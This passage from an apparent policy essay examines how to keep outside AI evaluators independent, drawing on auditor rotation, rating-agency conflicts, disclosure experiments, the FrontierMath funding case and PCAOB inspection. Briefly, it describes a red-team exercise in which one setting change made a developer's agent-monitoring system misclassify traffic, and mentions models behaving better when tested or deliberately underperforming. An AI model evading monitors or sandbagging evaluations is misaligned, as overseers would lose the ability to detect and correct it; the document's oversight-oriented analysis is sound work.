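The clean result practically rules out a failure rate of one in 100 answers but barely changes the odds of a rate of one in 10,000, which would produce 1,000 harmful answers in 10 million uses. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when tested. Redwood Research argues that current alignment assessments are less reliable than developers' reports suggest.

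METR has tried to keep readers from expecting too much of its work. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim it had audited anything, and that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Financial auditors had called their verdict an opinion for forty years, but in the 1970s the public still expected too much of them.

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI argue that evaluation does harm even when evaluators are honest. They think developers should have to prove their systems safe, but evaluation makes outsiders prove a system dangerous, and people then take the lack of such proof as reassurance. They also say that evaluation draws money and talent away from the campaign for binding laws, without which a developer can ignore a bad result. Defenders reply that legislators find it easier to require evaluations when organisations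 able to do them already exist. The Illinois law gives this argument some support, since AVERI endorsed the bill. But the law does not meet the campaigners' demand, because an audit of compliance does not prove that a model is safe.

Stronger safeguards for independence could make false assurance worse. A clean result is more believable from an evaluator with no ties to the developer than from Accenture, but the same 1,000 tests would be equally likely to miss rare failures whoever ran them. An evaluator can limit the misunderstanding by publishing what its tests could have detected. After 1,000 answers without a failure, for example, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate on questions of that kind is below about 0.3 per cent, and that it does not know how far below.

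## Rotating assessors and limiting job moves

An evaluator that starts with no ties to a developer may form them over time. After a few years, its staff know the developer's people, have their own earlier judgments to defend and have positions they want to keep. Arthur Andersen began auditing Waste Management before the company went public in 1971. According to the SEC, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer the company had as a public company, until 1997, had previously worked as an auditor at Andersen. A ban on consulting would not have prevented the long audit relationship or the hiring of former Andersen auditors.

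Regulators have tried rotating the lead audit partner, requiring companies to change audit firms, and making audit staff wait before they join a client. Partner rotation lets the firm keep its client and its files, but the new partner signing the opinion has no past decisions on the account to protect. Requiring a change of firm also removes the future fees that might tempt the old firm to be lenient. A waiting period makes it harder for a client to reward an auditor with a job.

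Suppose a client pays its audit firm $2 million a year, leniency cuts the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, and the expected loss from exposure is $2.5 million. Under a ten-year limit, a firm in its third year has seven years of fees ahead, so leniency is worth 0.3 × $14 million, or $4.2 million, which exceeds the expected loss. In the seventh year only $6 million of fees remain, so leniency is worth $1.8 million, less than the expected loss. A term limit therefore does the most good near the end of the term and little at the start. Even near the end, the firm may be lenient in the hope of selling the client consulting later, because the ban on other services no longer applies once it stops being the auditor.

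### Limits on partners, firms and rating agencies

Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the lead audit partner and the partner who reviews the audit to rotate off a company's audit after five years. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms, but it asked the General Accounting Office to study the idea. The office concluded in 2003 that mandatory firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, given the cost and the loss of auditors' knowledge of the client.

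The PCAOB reopened the question in August 2011, when it asked for comments on limiting audit firms to fixed terms. At the time, the 100 largest listed companies had kept the same auditor for 28 years on average. The PCAOB received more than 600 letters, most of them opposed, and in July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 for a bill forbidding it to require rotation. The Senate never passed the bill, but the PCAOB dropped the project.

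European regulators require companies to change both their audit partner and their audit firm, as Pettinicchio (2020) explains in *Empirical evidence*. The 2014 regulation that capped non-audit fees also limits an audit firm to ten years with a listed company, bank or insurer. Member states may allow 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if it appoints two firms to audit it jointly. With these extensions, a firm can keep a client for most of a partner's career.

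In 2011 the European Commission proposed broad rotation of credit rating agencies, but the 2013 law requires it only for re-securitisations. These are securities built from pieces of earlier securitisations, as many CDOs were. An agency may rate new re-securitisations backed by assets from the same originator for at most four years. The rule exempts small agencies, and it lapses when at least four agencies each rate more than a tenth of the market. By 2013 issuers were selling few re-securitisations, so the rule has applied to few deals. For ordinary ratings, the EU requires individual analysts to rotate, but not agencies.

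| Who must change or wait | Longest term | Time away |
|---|---|---|
| Lead and reviewing audit partners, US | 5 years | 5 years |
| Main audit partners, EU | 7 years | 3 years |
| Audit firm, EU | 10 years, or up to 20 or 24 with extensions | 4 years |
| Rating agency for re-securitisations, EU | 4 years | As long as the contract lasted, up to 4 years |
| Lead rating analyst, EU | 4 years | 2 years |
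| Audit staff taking a senior finance job at a client, US | No limit | 1 year |

### Forced changes in Italy and China

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975, so it has the longest record of the rule's effects. Companies appointed an auditor for three years and could renew twice, for a maximum of nine years. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) compares fees, working hours and the quality of reported earnings around forced changes with those in ordinary years.

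Outgoing firms did not cut their hours in the final year, but they charged about 7 per cent more than normal. Incoming firms worked about 17 per cent more hours in their first year, as they learned the client's business, and charged about 16 per cent less. Their income per hour was therefore roughly 28 per cent below normal. Their later fee increases more than made up for the discount, so companies paid more overall. Earnings quality was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. The researchers concluded that the Italian evidence did not support compulsory rotation.

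The study compares early and later years of auditors' tenure at Italian companies, all under a nine-year limit. It therefore cannot show how the ninth year compares with the twenty-eighth, or whether knowing that a rival would soon inspect its work made each firm more careful throughout.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta studied the same Italian setting in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2014) and offered a different reason for the weaker early years. A firm in its first or second term wants to be reappointed, but a firm in its third term knows it has to leave. They expected audits to be best in the third term and found that they were. Learning about the client would also make the third term better than the first, so the pattern fits both explanations. If the problem is mostly learning, longer terms are better, but if it is mostly the wish for reappointment, a single non-renewable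 term would remove that wish without necessarily making changes more frequent.

*The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio, 2015), a review of several countries' experience, found that research had not proved that the benefits of mandatory rotation outweigh the costs. Pettinicchio notes that requiring changes of both partner and firm might bring a new perspective more often, but might also discourage auditors from putting effort into understanding a client they will soon lose.

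The case for changing only the partner is better. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used Chinese records of audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make companies accept before they publish their accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner probably expects a successor to read the file soon, and the successor has no earlier decisions on the audit to defend. Adjustments are more direct evidence of an auditor's strictness than unexplained accruals, because they record changes the auditor required. Companies might have submitted worse accounts to test a new partner, but that would not explain the rise in the old partner's last year.

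In *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014) followed 273 Chinese listed companies from 2004 to 2011 and found better audits in the three years after a partner change. The improvement was greatest in provinces where many audit firms competed and legal institutions were weak, and they found none where a few large firms dominated or legal institutions were more developed. Audits in those provinces may already have been good, leaving less to improve.

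Chinese partners could also return to former clients after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that partners who came back tended to treat those clients favourably. Companies that had faced larger audit adjustments just before the two years ended were more likely to get their old partner back. With such a short break, a company can wait for its old partner to replace a stricter one.

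### Analysts who joined the companies they rated

Rating analysts often leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they have rated, or at the banks that arrange the securities. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) tested whether analysts rate a future employer generously before they leave, by comparing their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies.

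Suppose S&P and Moody's both rate a company BBB, and the S&P analyst is about to take a job there. In the analyst's final year, S&P raises the rating one step to BBB+ and Moody's does not. If the gap between the agencies has stayed the same for companies that did not hire the analyst who rated them, the extra step looks like a favour. Economists call this method of comparing the change in one group with the change in another difference-in-differences.

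The researchers found that departing analysts inflated ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, but not those of the other companies they rated, so general optimism doesn't explain the inflation. A company might hire the analyst who sincerely thinks best of it, but then its rating should have been at least as informative as before. The inflated ratings became less informative when measured against market indicators of the companies' credit quality.

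Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reaches a more favourable view of analysts' moves to investment banks. The prospect of a bank job could tempt analysts to give generous ratings, but it could also encourage them to impress future employers by doing good work. Among analysts of securitised products, those whom banks later hired outperformed their colleagues on average, except on securities underwritten by their future employer, where they did no better than anyone else. Kempf concludes that the prospect of such jobs may, on average, strengthen the incentive to rate accurately. However, banks may simply have hired the most able analysts, in which case the prospect of a job made no difference.

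The two studies reach different conclusions, but both find problems when analysts rate the employer they are about to join. Kempf stresses that such cases are rare, according to ProMarket, an economics website at the University of Chicago. A ban on all moves would therefore lose the benefit of ambitious analysts to stop a small number of bad ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 takes a narrower approach, requiring agencies to disclose when analysts move to companies they helped to rate and to review the ratings for signs of influence. Removing an analyst from a company's rating as soon as job talks begin would go further, because a later review cannot help an investor who has already bought the bond.

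### Familiarity inside an AI developer

An auditor visits a client for a few weeks or months each year, but METR's team has desks at Anthropic, where staff may treat them as colleagues. In the role-playing experiments of Moore and colleagues, people favoured clients they had only just been assigned, so evaluators are unlikely to become stricter after years of working alongside a developer's staff.

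Familiarity is also the reason for placing evaluators inside developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how to organise such work, describes an exercise in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that monitoring could miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who had to start again every year would find fewer such flaws.

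Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside developers continuously, because models and safeguards change too fast for occasional visits. They accept that working closely with a developer for a long time could threaten evaluators' independence, and suggest rotating evaluators between successive reviews or having colleagues outside the developer periodically check the findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which faces the same tension, stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant and limits how long each can stay there.

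#### Changing the organisation

Replacing METR with another evaluator every few years would remove both old friendships and METR's interest in keeping the work. There are a few dozen evaluation organisations, but far fewer can investigate a developer from the inside, and an organisation can gain experience of doing so only if a developer lets it in. The Chinese result for markets dominated by a few firms is a weak warning here, because those provinces differ from AI evaluation in most other ways.

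Rotation also creates a problem that auditors rarely face to the same degree. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator leaving one would probably assess a direct competitor next, knowing how the first trains its models. Anthropic already withholds model architecture partly for this reason. To reassure developers, Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs with a competitor. If developers also applied a waiting period to assessments, an evaluator leaving Anthropic could not move straight to assessing OpenAI, and rotation would stall.

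A single non-renewable fixed-term contract, lasting more than a few weeks, would be easier to arrange for specific tasks. It would address the reappointment problem that the Italian researchers identified, which OpenAI's planned follow-up assessments also raise. A developer could still promise other work later, so the assessing organisation would need to wait for a period before working for that developer again.

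#### Changing the people

METR could replace two of its six people at Anthropic each year, so that nobody stayed longer than three years and at least four always had a year's experience or more. Replacing all six together every three years would impose the same limit but leave nobody who knew the systems. The Chinese evidence on partners suggests that changing the people can help even when the organisation stays the same.

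Rotating assessors and limiting job moves do not change what METR stands to lose if Anthropic ends the arrangement, and both measures require more people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. With teams of six at four developers, it would have 24 people embedded and would need eight replacements a year. Charnock and colleagues recognise that rotation works only if evaluators have enough people, and treat outside review as the fallback.

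#### A second evaluator's review

Review by someone outside the team keeps the experienced assessors in place and adds a reader who has no friendships at the developer, but it is hard to get that reader the evidence. The terms at Anthropic keep METR's embedded team apart from METR colleagues, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* stressed, so METR cannot simply ask one of those colleagues to check the files. A colleague who reads only the public report can check its logic but not the evidence behind it.

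The heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic's research would have benefited from another reader. METR disclosed that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. An evaluator's sympathies can influence its conclusions most when the evidence is ambiguous, even if nobody intends it.

Developers could admit the reviewer on the same confidential terms as the main team, for perhaps two weeks each quarter, and let the reviewer publish a short statement of agreement or dissent. The embedded team would know that the reviewer would soon read its files, much as a departing Chinese audit partner knows that a successor will. On a smaller scale, METR shared its October exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research. However, the two organisations are close to each other and to the same research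 community, and a reviewer from a government institute or a university would be more independent.

Anthropic said in October that it was in early discussions with several further organisations, including Hugging Face. Adding evaluators will give a second opinion only if their tasks overlap. If SecureBio examines biological risk and METR examines misbehaving agents, each remains the only outside judge of its subject. Overlap would also be needed to test AI evaluators for inflated judgments. Cornaggia and colleagues could detect inflated ratings only because several agencies had rated the same companies.

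### Waiting periods and shares

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend waiting periods for people moving between industry and audit roles in either direction. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer may soften a report. Someone who has just left a developer may have to judge safeguards they helped build, and may still see the staff there as colleagues.

US rules offer a limited model. The one-year wait for auditors covers only senior finance jobs at the client, and certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. A similar rule for evaluators who led or signed an assessment would leave junior staff free to move. A one-year delay reduces the financial reward for moving but doesn't remove it. If a job at a developer would raise someone's pay by $300,000 a year for ten years, waiting a year would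 still leave $2.7 million of the $3 million gain.

A waiting period that covered every frontier developer would protect trade secrets better, but it would shut evaluation staff out of most of the best-paid jobs in their field for a year. Charnock and colleagues warn that waiting periods could make recruitment harder, and METR already competes with developers for staff. The evaluator could pay departing staff during their waiting year. If two of six embedded staff left each year and each cost $400,000, the total would be $800,000 a year. METR could now afford that, but small groups, such as those that depend on OpenAI's testing fees, probably could not.

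A complete ban on former developer staff would exclude many of the people best able to find problems, and Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical and undesirable. Barring new assessors only from systems they worked on would exclude fewer of them. A former member of OpenAI's monitoring team could assess Anthropic's monitors immediately and OpenAI's after several years, although they might still have an interest in seeing Anthropic do badly.

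Shares call for a stricter rule because the financial interest lasts after friendships have faded. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. US audit rules forbid the people on an audit and their immediate families from owning shares in the client. An AI evaluator with $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $200,000 if a report cut the shares' value by a tenth. Former staff cannot always sell shares in a private company, so those who still hold them, or whose spouses do, should not assess that developer. Shares in a competitor create a temptation to be too harsh, and because there are so few developers, one old stock grant could disqualify a person from assessing any of them.

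## Disclosing fees and other ties

When regulators allow a tie between an assessor and its client, they usually make one of them publish it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure, however much they differ otherwise. Disclosure disrupts the arrangement very little, since the company keeps its assessor and the assessor keeps its fee.

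Disclosure could help in two ways. Readers who know about a fee can give the verdict less weight, and a company that has to publish an embarrassing arrangement may decide against it. The first is difficult for readers. For it to work, Cain argues in the doctoral dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, readers must be able to judge how far the tie influenced the verdict and correct for it, and the disclosure must not do harm that they fail to correct.

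Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI models are dangerous. An evaluator with no ties passes all 900 safe models and 20 dangerous ones, so about 2.2 per cent of the models it passes are dangerous. An evaluator with a stake in the result passes the same safe models and 40 dangerous ones, which raises the share to about 4.3 per cent. A reader who knows these rates and learns of the stake should roughly double their estimate of the chance that a passed model is dangerous. But disclosure reveals only that the stake exists, so a reader who doesn't know how many more dangerous models such evaluators miss can only guess at the correction.

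### Audit fees and rating records

In 1978 the SEC first required American companies to disclose their auditors' non-audit work, but it dropped the rule in 1982. It adopted a new rule in 2000, and from February 2001 companies had to tell shareholders how much they had paid the auditor for the audit, for designing and installing financial information systems, and for everything else.

The last category combined consulting, tax work and tasks close to auditing, so a large figure could come from any of them. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC changed the categories to audit, audit-related, tax and other fees. It also required companies to report two years of figures and explain how their audit committees approved the work.

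Rating agencies publish more about their accuracy than about their income. In the US, they must report how often ratings at each grade changed or ended in default over one, three and ten years, and publish the histories of individual ratings. The form that accompanies a rating must also state who paid for it and whether the payer bought other services. In the EU, agencies send performance data to a public database and give the supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority, an annual list of the fees they charged each client. The supervisor can use that list to check whether clients who pay more get better grades, but investors can't use it to discount a rating because it isn't public.

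A record of defaults shows how often a rating agency has been wrong, which a fee disclosure does not. However, the record comes late, and a good average over thousands of ordinary bonds can hide a few bad ratings for large clients.

### Investors' response to audit fees

Accounting researchers compared investors' behaviour before and after the first fee disclosures. A company's share price usually moves when its quarterly profit beats or misses forecasts, but investors who doubt the accounts should react less. After the disclosures, share prices responded less to profit surprises at companies that paid their auditors large non-audit fees than at other companies. The same groups had shown no such gap the year before, which suggests that investors learned something from the fee figures.

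The result depended on how the researchers measured fees. It held when "large" meant more than $738,000, the cutoff for the top third of companies, but not when it meant more than the median of $369,000 or when they used a continuous measure. Perhaps only big sums worried investors. The researchers also warned that high fees might be a sign of something else, such as a reorganisation that makes this year's profit a poor guide to next year's.

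Some investors probably discounted sound accounts from these companies, since most studies found no clear link between non-audit fees and bad accounting in the typical company. Their caution makes more sense as protection against a rare disaster like Enron.

There is less evidence that embarrassment changed what boards did. Companies bought much less non-audit work from their auditors after 2001, but Congress banned several kinds of it only 17 months after the first disclosures. Purchases of tax services, which remained legal, also fell. Boards may have wanted to avoid criticism of the published figures, although they had many other reasons to be careful after Enron.

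### Experiments with coins and houses

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, an article with the same title as the dissertation, reported an experiment in which disclosure made advice worse. The participants were 147 Carnegie Mellon University students. Eighty of them estimated the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The jars were worth between $10.01 and $27.06. The other 67 students were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, an estimator received a suggested value written by an adviser.

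Estimators in all three groups earned more for accuracy. In one group the advisers did too, so nobody had a conflict of interest. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers disclosed this incentive to the estimators in only one of those two groups, in large bold type just below the adviser's suggestion. Advisers also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate.

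| Average across the jars (true value $18.16) | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

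Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00 and the estimators' average answer by $1.33, so estimators offset only about two-thirds of the extra exaggeration. Their errors were significantly larger than when the conflict was hidden, and their earnings were lower, though the difference in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the listener to discount a suggestion can raise it to compensate, which they call strategic exaggeration. An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they call moral licensing.

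The disclosed group's average answer in the table, $18.14, was almost exactly the true average. This is not good evidence that disclosure helped, because students generally underestimated the coins and inflated advice pushed their answers up towards the truth. Individual answers were still further off, but the underestimation makes this result harder to interpret, since an estimator who sensibly distrusted a high suggestion could end up further from the right answer.

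A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people estimated more accurately. Each adviser worked with the same estimator for four rounds and had to write out any disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,400 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,500, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those who disclosed their conflict $255,394. Advisers who disclosed again exaggerated more, even though they were now dealing repeatedly with the same person.

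People have trouble ignoring a number once they have seen it. Cain describes a test in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the US after seeing a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. The researchers warned some of them that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The misleading figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

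Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found further evidence of strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. They also found that showing listeners biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy. A second opinion gives people some idea of how much to discount the first, which disclosure alone does not.

### Where the results may not apply

Advisers in the coin experiment were anonymous, so their advice could not damage their careers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a later version in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make a conflict worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In ratings, however, the issuers are the clients, and competition for them probably led agencies to give higher ratings.

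The original authors did not claim that disclosure always backfires, according to Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*. Later experiments have had conflicting results, and some suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. They think the more common danger in medicine is a sincere but biased professional, who gives the listener no such clue.

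*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews evidence from outside the laboratory on laws that make drug companies publish their payments to doctors. After Massachusetts passed such a law, doctors there wrote fewer prescriptions for several types of drug, both branded and generic. The federal law of 2012 hardly changed the average payment, but companies then paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that posted the payments publicly, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less afterwards, and those who had accepted more than $100 received more.

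Disclosure seems to have discouraged payments to the doctors who had the least to lose by refusing them. A similar rule for AI evaluators might lead a university group to give up a $5,000 testing fee that was unlikely to affect its findings, while a firm with a contract worth millions would keep it and accept the publicity.

### The FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems for testing models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 2.0 per cent for the best earlier model. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark the same day.

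The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that the first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about the funding. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that most had believed only Epoch would use their problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the institute had made mistakes.

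OpenAI's payment for the FrontierMath benchmark mattered less than the rights and access that came with it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and answers for all but 50. OpenAI would receive only the questions for those 50, which Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

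A developer that holds the answers could train its model on them. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not done so and had downloaded the problems only long after it fixed the model's training data. Outsiders could not check this, and Epoch's lead mathematician said in January 2025 that the institute had not yet verified the 25 per cent score. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, the model solved about 10 per cent of the problems. The public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December 2024, and Epoch used a different selection of problems, so the gap is not evidence of cheating. But in December, few readers knew of any reason to wait for Epoch's own test.

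Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 results. It conceded that the agreement had not prevented it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. It promised that in future it would disclose industry funding and data access from the outset, both publicly and to contributors before they take part.

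Epoch's new practice would fail if Epoch again signed a contract that let the sponsor decide when to disclose. The testing agreement that OpenAI published a year later still treated the contract's terms as confidential. An evaluator should settle what it may reveal about the arrangement before accepting money or access, because afterwards the developer has little reason to agree to disclosure.

### What AI evaluators disclose

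*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) summarises the conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum proposed in 2025. They cover access to the model, pay that depends on the findings, and recusal of people with conflicts of interest. Under the forum's AEF-1 standard, SecureBio disclosed that its time with GPT-6 Astra had been shortened, which shows how such conditions can help readers.

Most readers learn about outside tests from system cards, which report few of them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 cards and found that developers had done 68 per cent of them internally. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card, and some of them had received money from developers they helped to evaluate. The paper could count only the payments that evaluators or funders had disclosed. Developers write a separate contract for each evaluator and rarely publish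 the terms, according to Brundage and colleagues. They want disclosure of financial relationships to be compulsory, though they think transparency alone cannot justify trust when so much of the evidence is confidential.

The best disclosures of 2026 concern publication rights, as in METR's reports on Anthropic's veto and redactions. On its website, METR names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and free tokens. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any unmitigated conflict of interest. METR therefore decides which conflicts it has dealt with well enough to leave out. Readers could judge those decisions better if METR listed every conflict and explained what it had done about each.

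If METR disclosed only its financial ties, it would seem to have almost no ties to developers. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Evaluators should therefore also disclose who can end their access, and on what grounds.

Unlike the advisers in the coin experiment, AI evaluators have journalists and rival researchers among their readers, who can follow up a disclosed tie. Anthropic's announcement that it would pay Accenture drew criticism within days, but Anthropic went ahead with the contract anyway. Ordinary users are more like the students with the coins. They have no way to work out how much less to trust a report because its author received $400,000, and they may remember only that the model passed.

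### A specimen disclosure

UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards*, which sets out rules for the school's paid assessments of AI systems, is a useful starting point. Under these rules, fees do not depend on the findings, assessors fix their scoring criteria before they see the system's answers, and the applicant can correct facts but does not control the conclusions. An evaluator of frontier models should also disclose the size of each fee, since readers need to know whether it is 1 per cent of the evaluator's income or half of it. It should also state how each limit affected the findings, so that readers do not have to work out for themselves how much to discount them. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer's control over an evaluator's notes can undermine independence, so the specimen covers those too.

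The evaluator and the figures below are invented. The developer itself would also have to publish a list of the other evaluators it had engaged, because no single evaluator can know them all.

| Tie | Specimen statement |
|---|---|
| Money | The developer paid the evaluator a fixed fee of $400,000, or 16 per cent of the evaluator's income this year, regardless of the findings. It has bought nothing else from the evaluator in the past three years. The two are discussing a second assessment worth about $300,000. |
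| Credits | The developer also gave the evaluator free use of its models, worth $60,000 at list prices. This assessment used $45,000 of it, and the evaluator may spend the rest on other research. |
| Access | The evaluator asked for 20 business days and received 12. It tested the model with and without safeguards but could not read the model's reasoning, so it cannot say whether the model deliberately did badly on any test. The developer can end access at any time without giving a reason. |
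| Publication rights | The developer could correct facts and remove trade secrets but could not veto the report. It removed two passages, one of which supported the conclusion on biological risk. Readers should treat that conclusion as the evaluator's opinion, since they cannot check the evidence. The evaluator keeps its notes and first draft. |
| Equity and people | No one on the team, and no one in their immediate families, owns shares in the developer or its competitors. One employee's spouse works for the developer, and that employee took no part in the assessment. |

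## Public boards that license and inspect assessors

Readers have to take most of a disclosure like the specimen above on trust, because only someone who can open the evaluator's files can check whether its tests support its conclusions. Until 2002, no one outside the profession made such checks on American auditors. Before then, the large firms reviewed one another's procedures every three years, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean report about a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress gave the job of inspecting audit firms to the PCAOB.

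### How the PCAOB works

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a private nonprofit corporation with public powers. The SEC appoints its five members. Exactly two must be accountants, so the profession cannot hold a majority.

An accounting firm has to register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the US. In its application, the firm discloses its clients, fees and any legal proceedings against it, and agrees to produce documents and testimony on request. A firm that later refuses can lose its registration, and therefore all its listed clients.

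Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. They choose which audits to examine, mostly ones where they expect problems plus some at random, and the firm has no say. At each of the Big Four, they examine a little over 50 audits a year. They review only a few difficult parts of each audit, such as how the team tested revenue, by reading the working papers and questioning the people who did the work. If they think the team lacked the evidence for its opinion, they criticize the audit in writing and the firm replies.

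The PCAOB's public inspection report describes each serious deficiency but does not name the company, so investors cannot learn whose audit fell short. The report at first omits criticism of the audit firm's own quality controls. The PCAOB publishes that criticism only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months, which gives firms a good reason to fix them.

The board can also fine firms and individuals, bar people from auditing listed companies, or revoke a registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm a record $25 million after hundreds of staff cheated on training tests and the firm misled investigators. A firm can appeal to the SEC, and contested cases normally stay secret until the proceedings end.

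Listed companies pay most of the PCAOB's costs through a compulsory fee, roughly in proportion to their market value. The fee does not depend on what the inspectors think of a company's auditor, and the company cannot switch to a more lenient inspector. The SEC approves the board's budget and rules. Congress originally let the SEC remove board members only for serious failings, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010).

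Inspection makes a lenient auditor more likely to be caught. In the earlier example, leniency was worth $3 million to the auditor, against an expected loss of $2.5 million. Suppose inspectors examine 50 of a firm's 1,000 audits and recognise leniency 60 per cent of the time. This adds 3 percentage points to the chance of exposure. If discovery by an inspector cost the firm $50 million, as much as a public scandal, the expected loss would rise to $4 million, which is more than the auditor would gain from leniency.

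An inspector's finding usually costs an audit firm much less than a scandal, because the report does not name the client and seldom leads to a fine. If a finding costs the firm $2 million in remedial work and embarrassment, the expected loss rises by only $60,000, and leniency is still profitable. If inspectors focus on risky audits and examine one in five, they catch 12 per cent of the lenient ones, and a cost of $5 million per finding is then enough to make leniency unprofitable.

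### Evidence that inspection improves audits

The PCAOB's best-known figure is its deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The rate fell from 46 per cent in 2023 to 39 per cent in 2024, and from 26 to 20 per cent at the Big Four. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors tend to pick audits that are likely to have problems. The accounts in a deficient audit may still be correct. Because the rate can also rise when inspectors become stricter, it is weak evidence of whether inspection works.

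Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, looked at investors' behaviour instead. Companies came under the inspection regime at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so those already under it could be compared with those still waiting. Once the regime applied, share prices responded more strongly to earnings news and trading around annual reports increased, so investors seem to have trusted the figures more. The staggered start makes it less likely that another reform of the time explains the result. But greater trust does not show that the figures became more accurate, since investors may have been reassured by the mere existence of a regulator.

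*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) examines audit work more directly. Since 2004, auditors of larger listed companies have also had to judge the company's internal controls, the checks that stop errors and fraud from reaching the accounts. When inspectors criticised more of a firm's work on controls, the firm afterwards gave more clients an adverse opinion on them. The firms also gave more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts contained misstatements at the time, which suggests they were identifying weak controls rather than failing clients indiscriminately. Audit fees rose too, which is consistent with the firms doing more work.

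Inspectors' access to audit files matters. Some countries long refused to let American inspectors see the files of local firms that audited US-listed companies. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors in countries that allowed inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more control weaknesses than auditors in countries that did not. China kept the inspectors out for more than a decade, until Congress threatened in 2020 to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. When inspectors examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm in 2022, they found serious deficiencies in seven.

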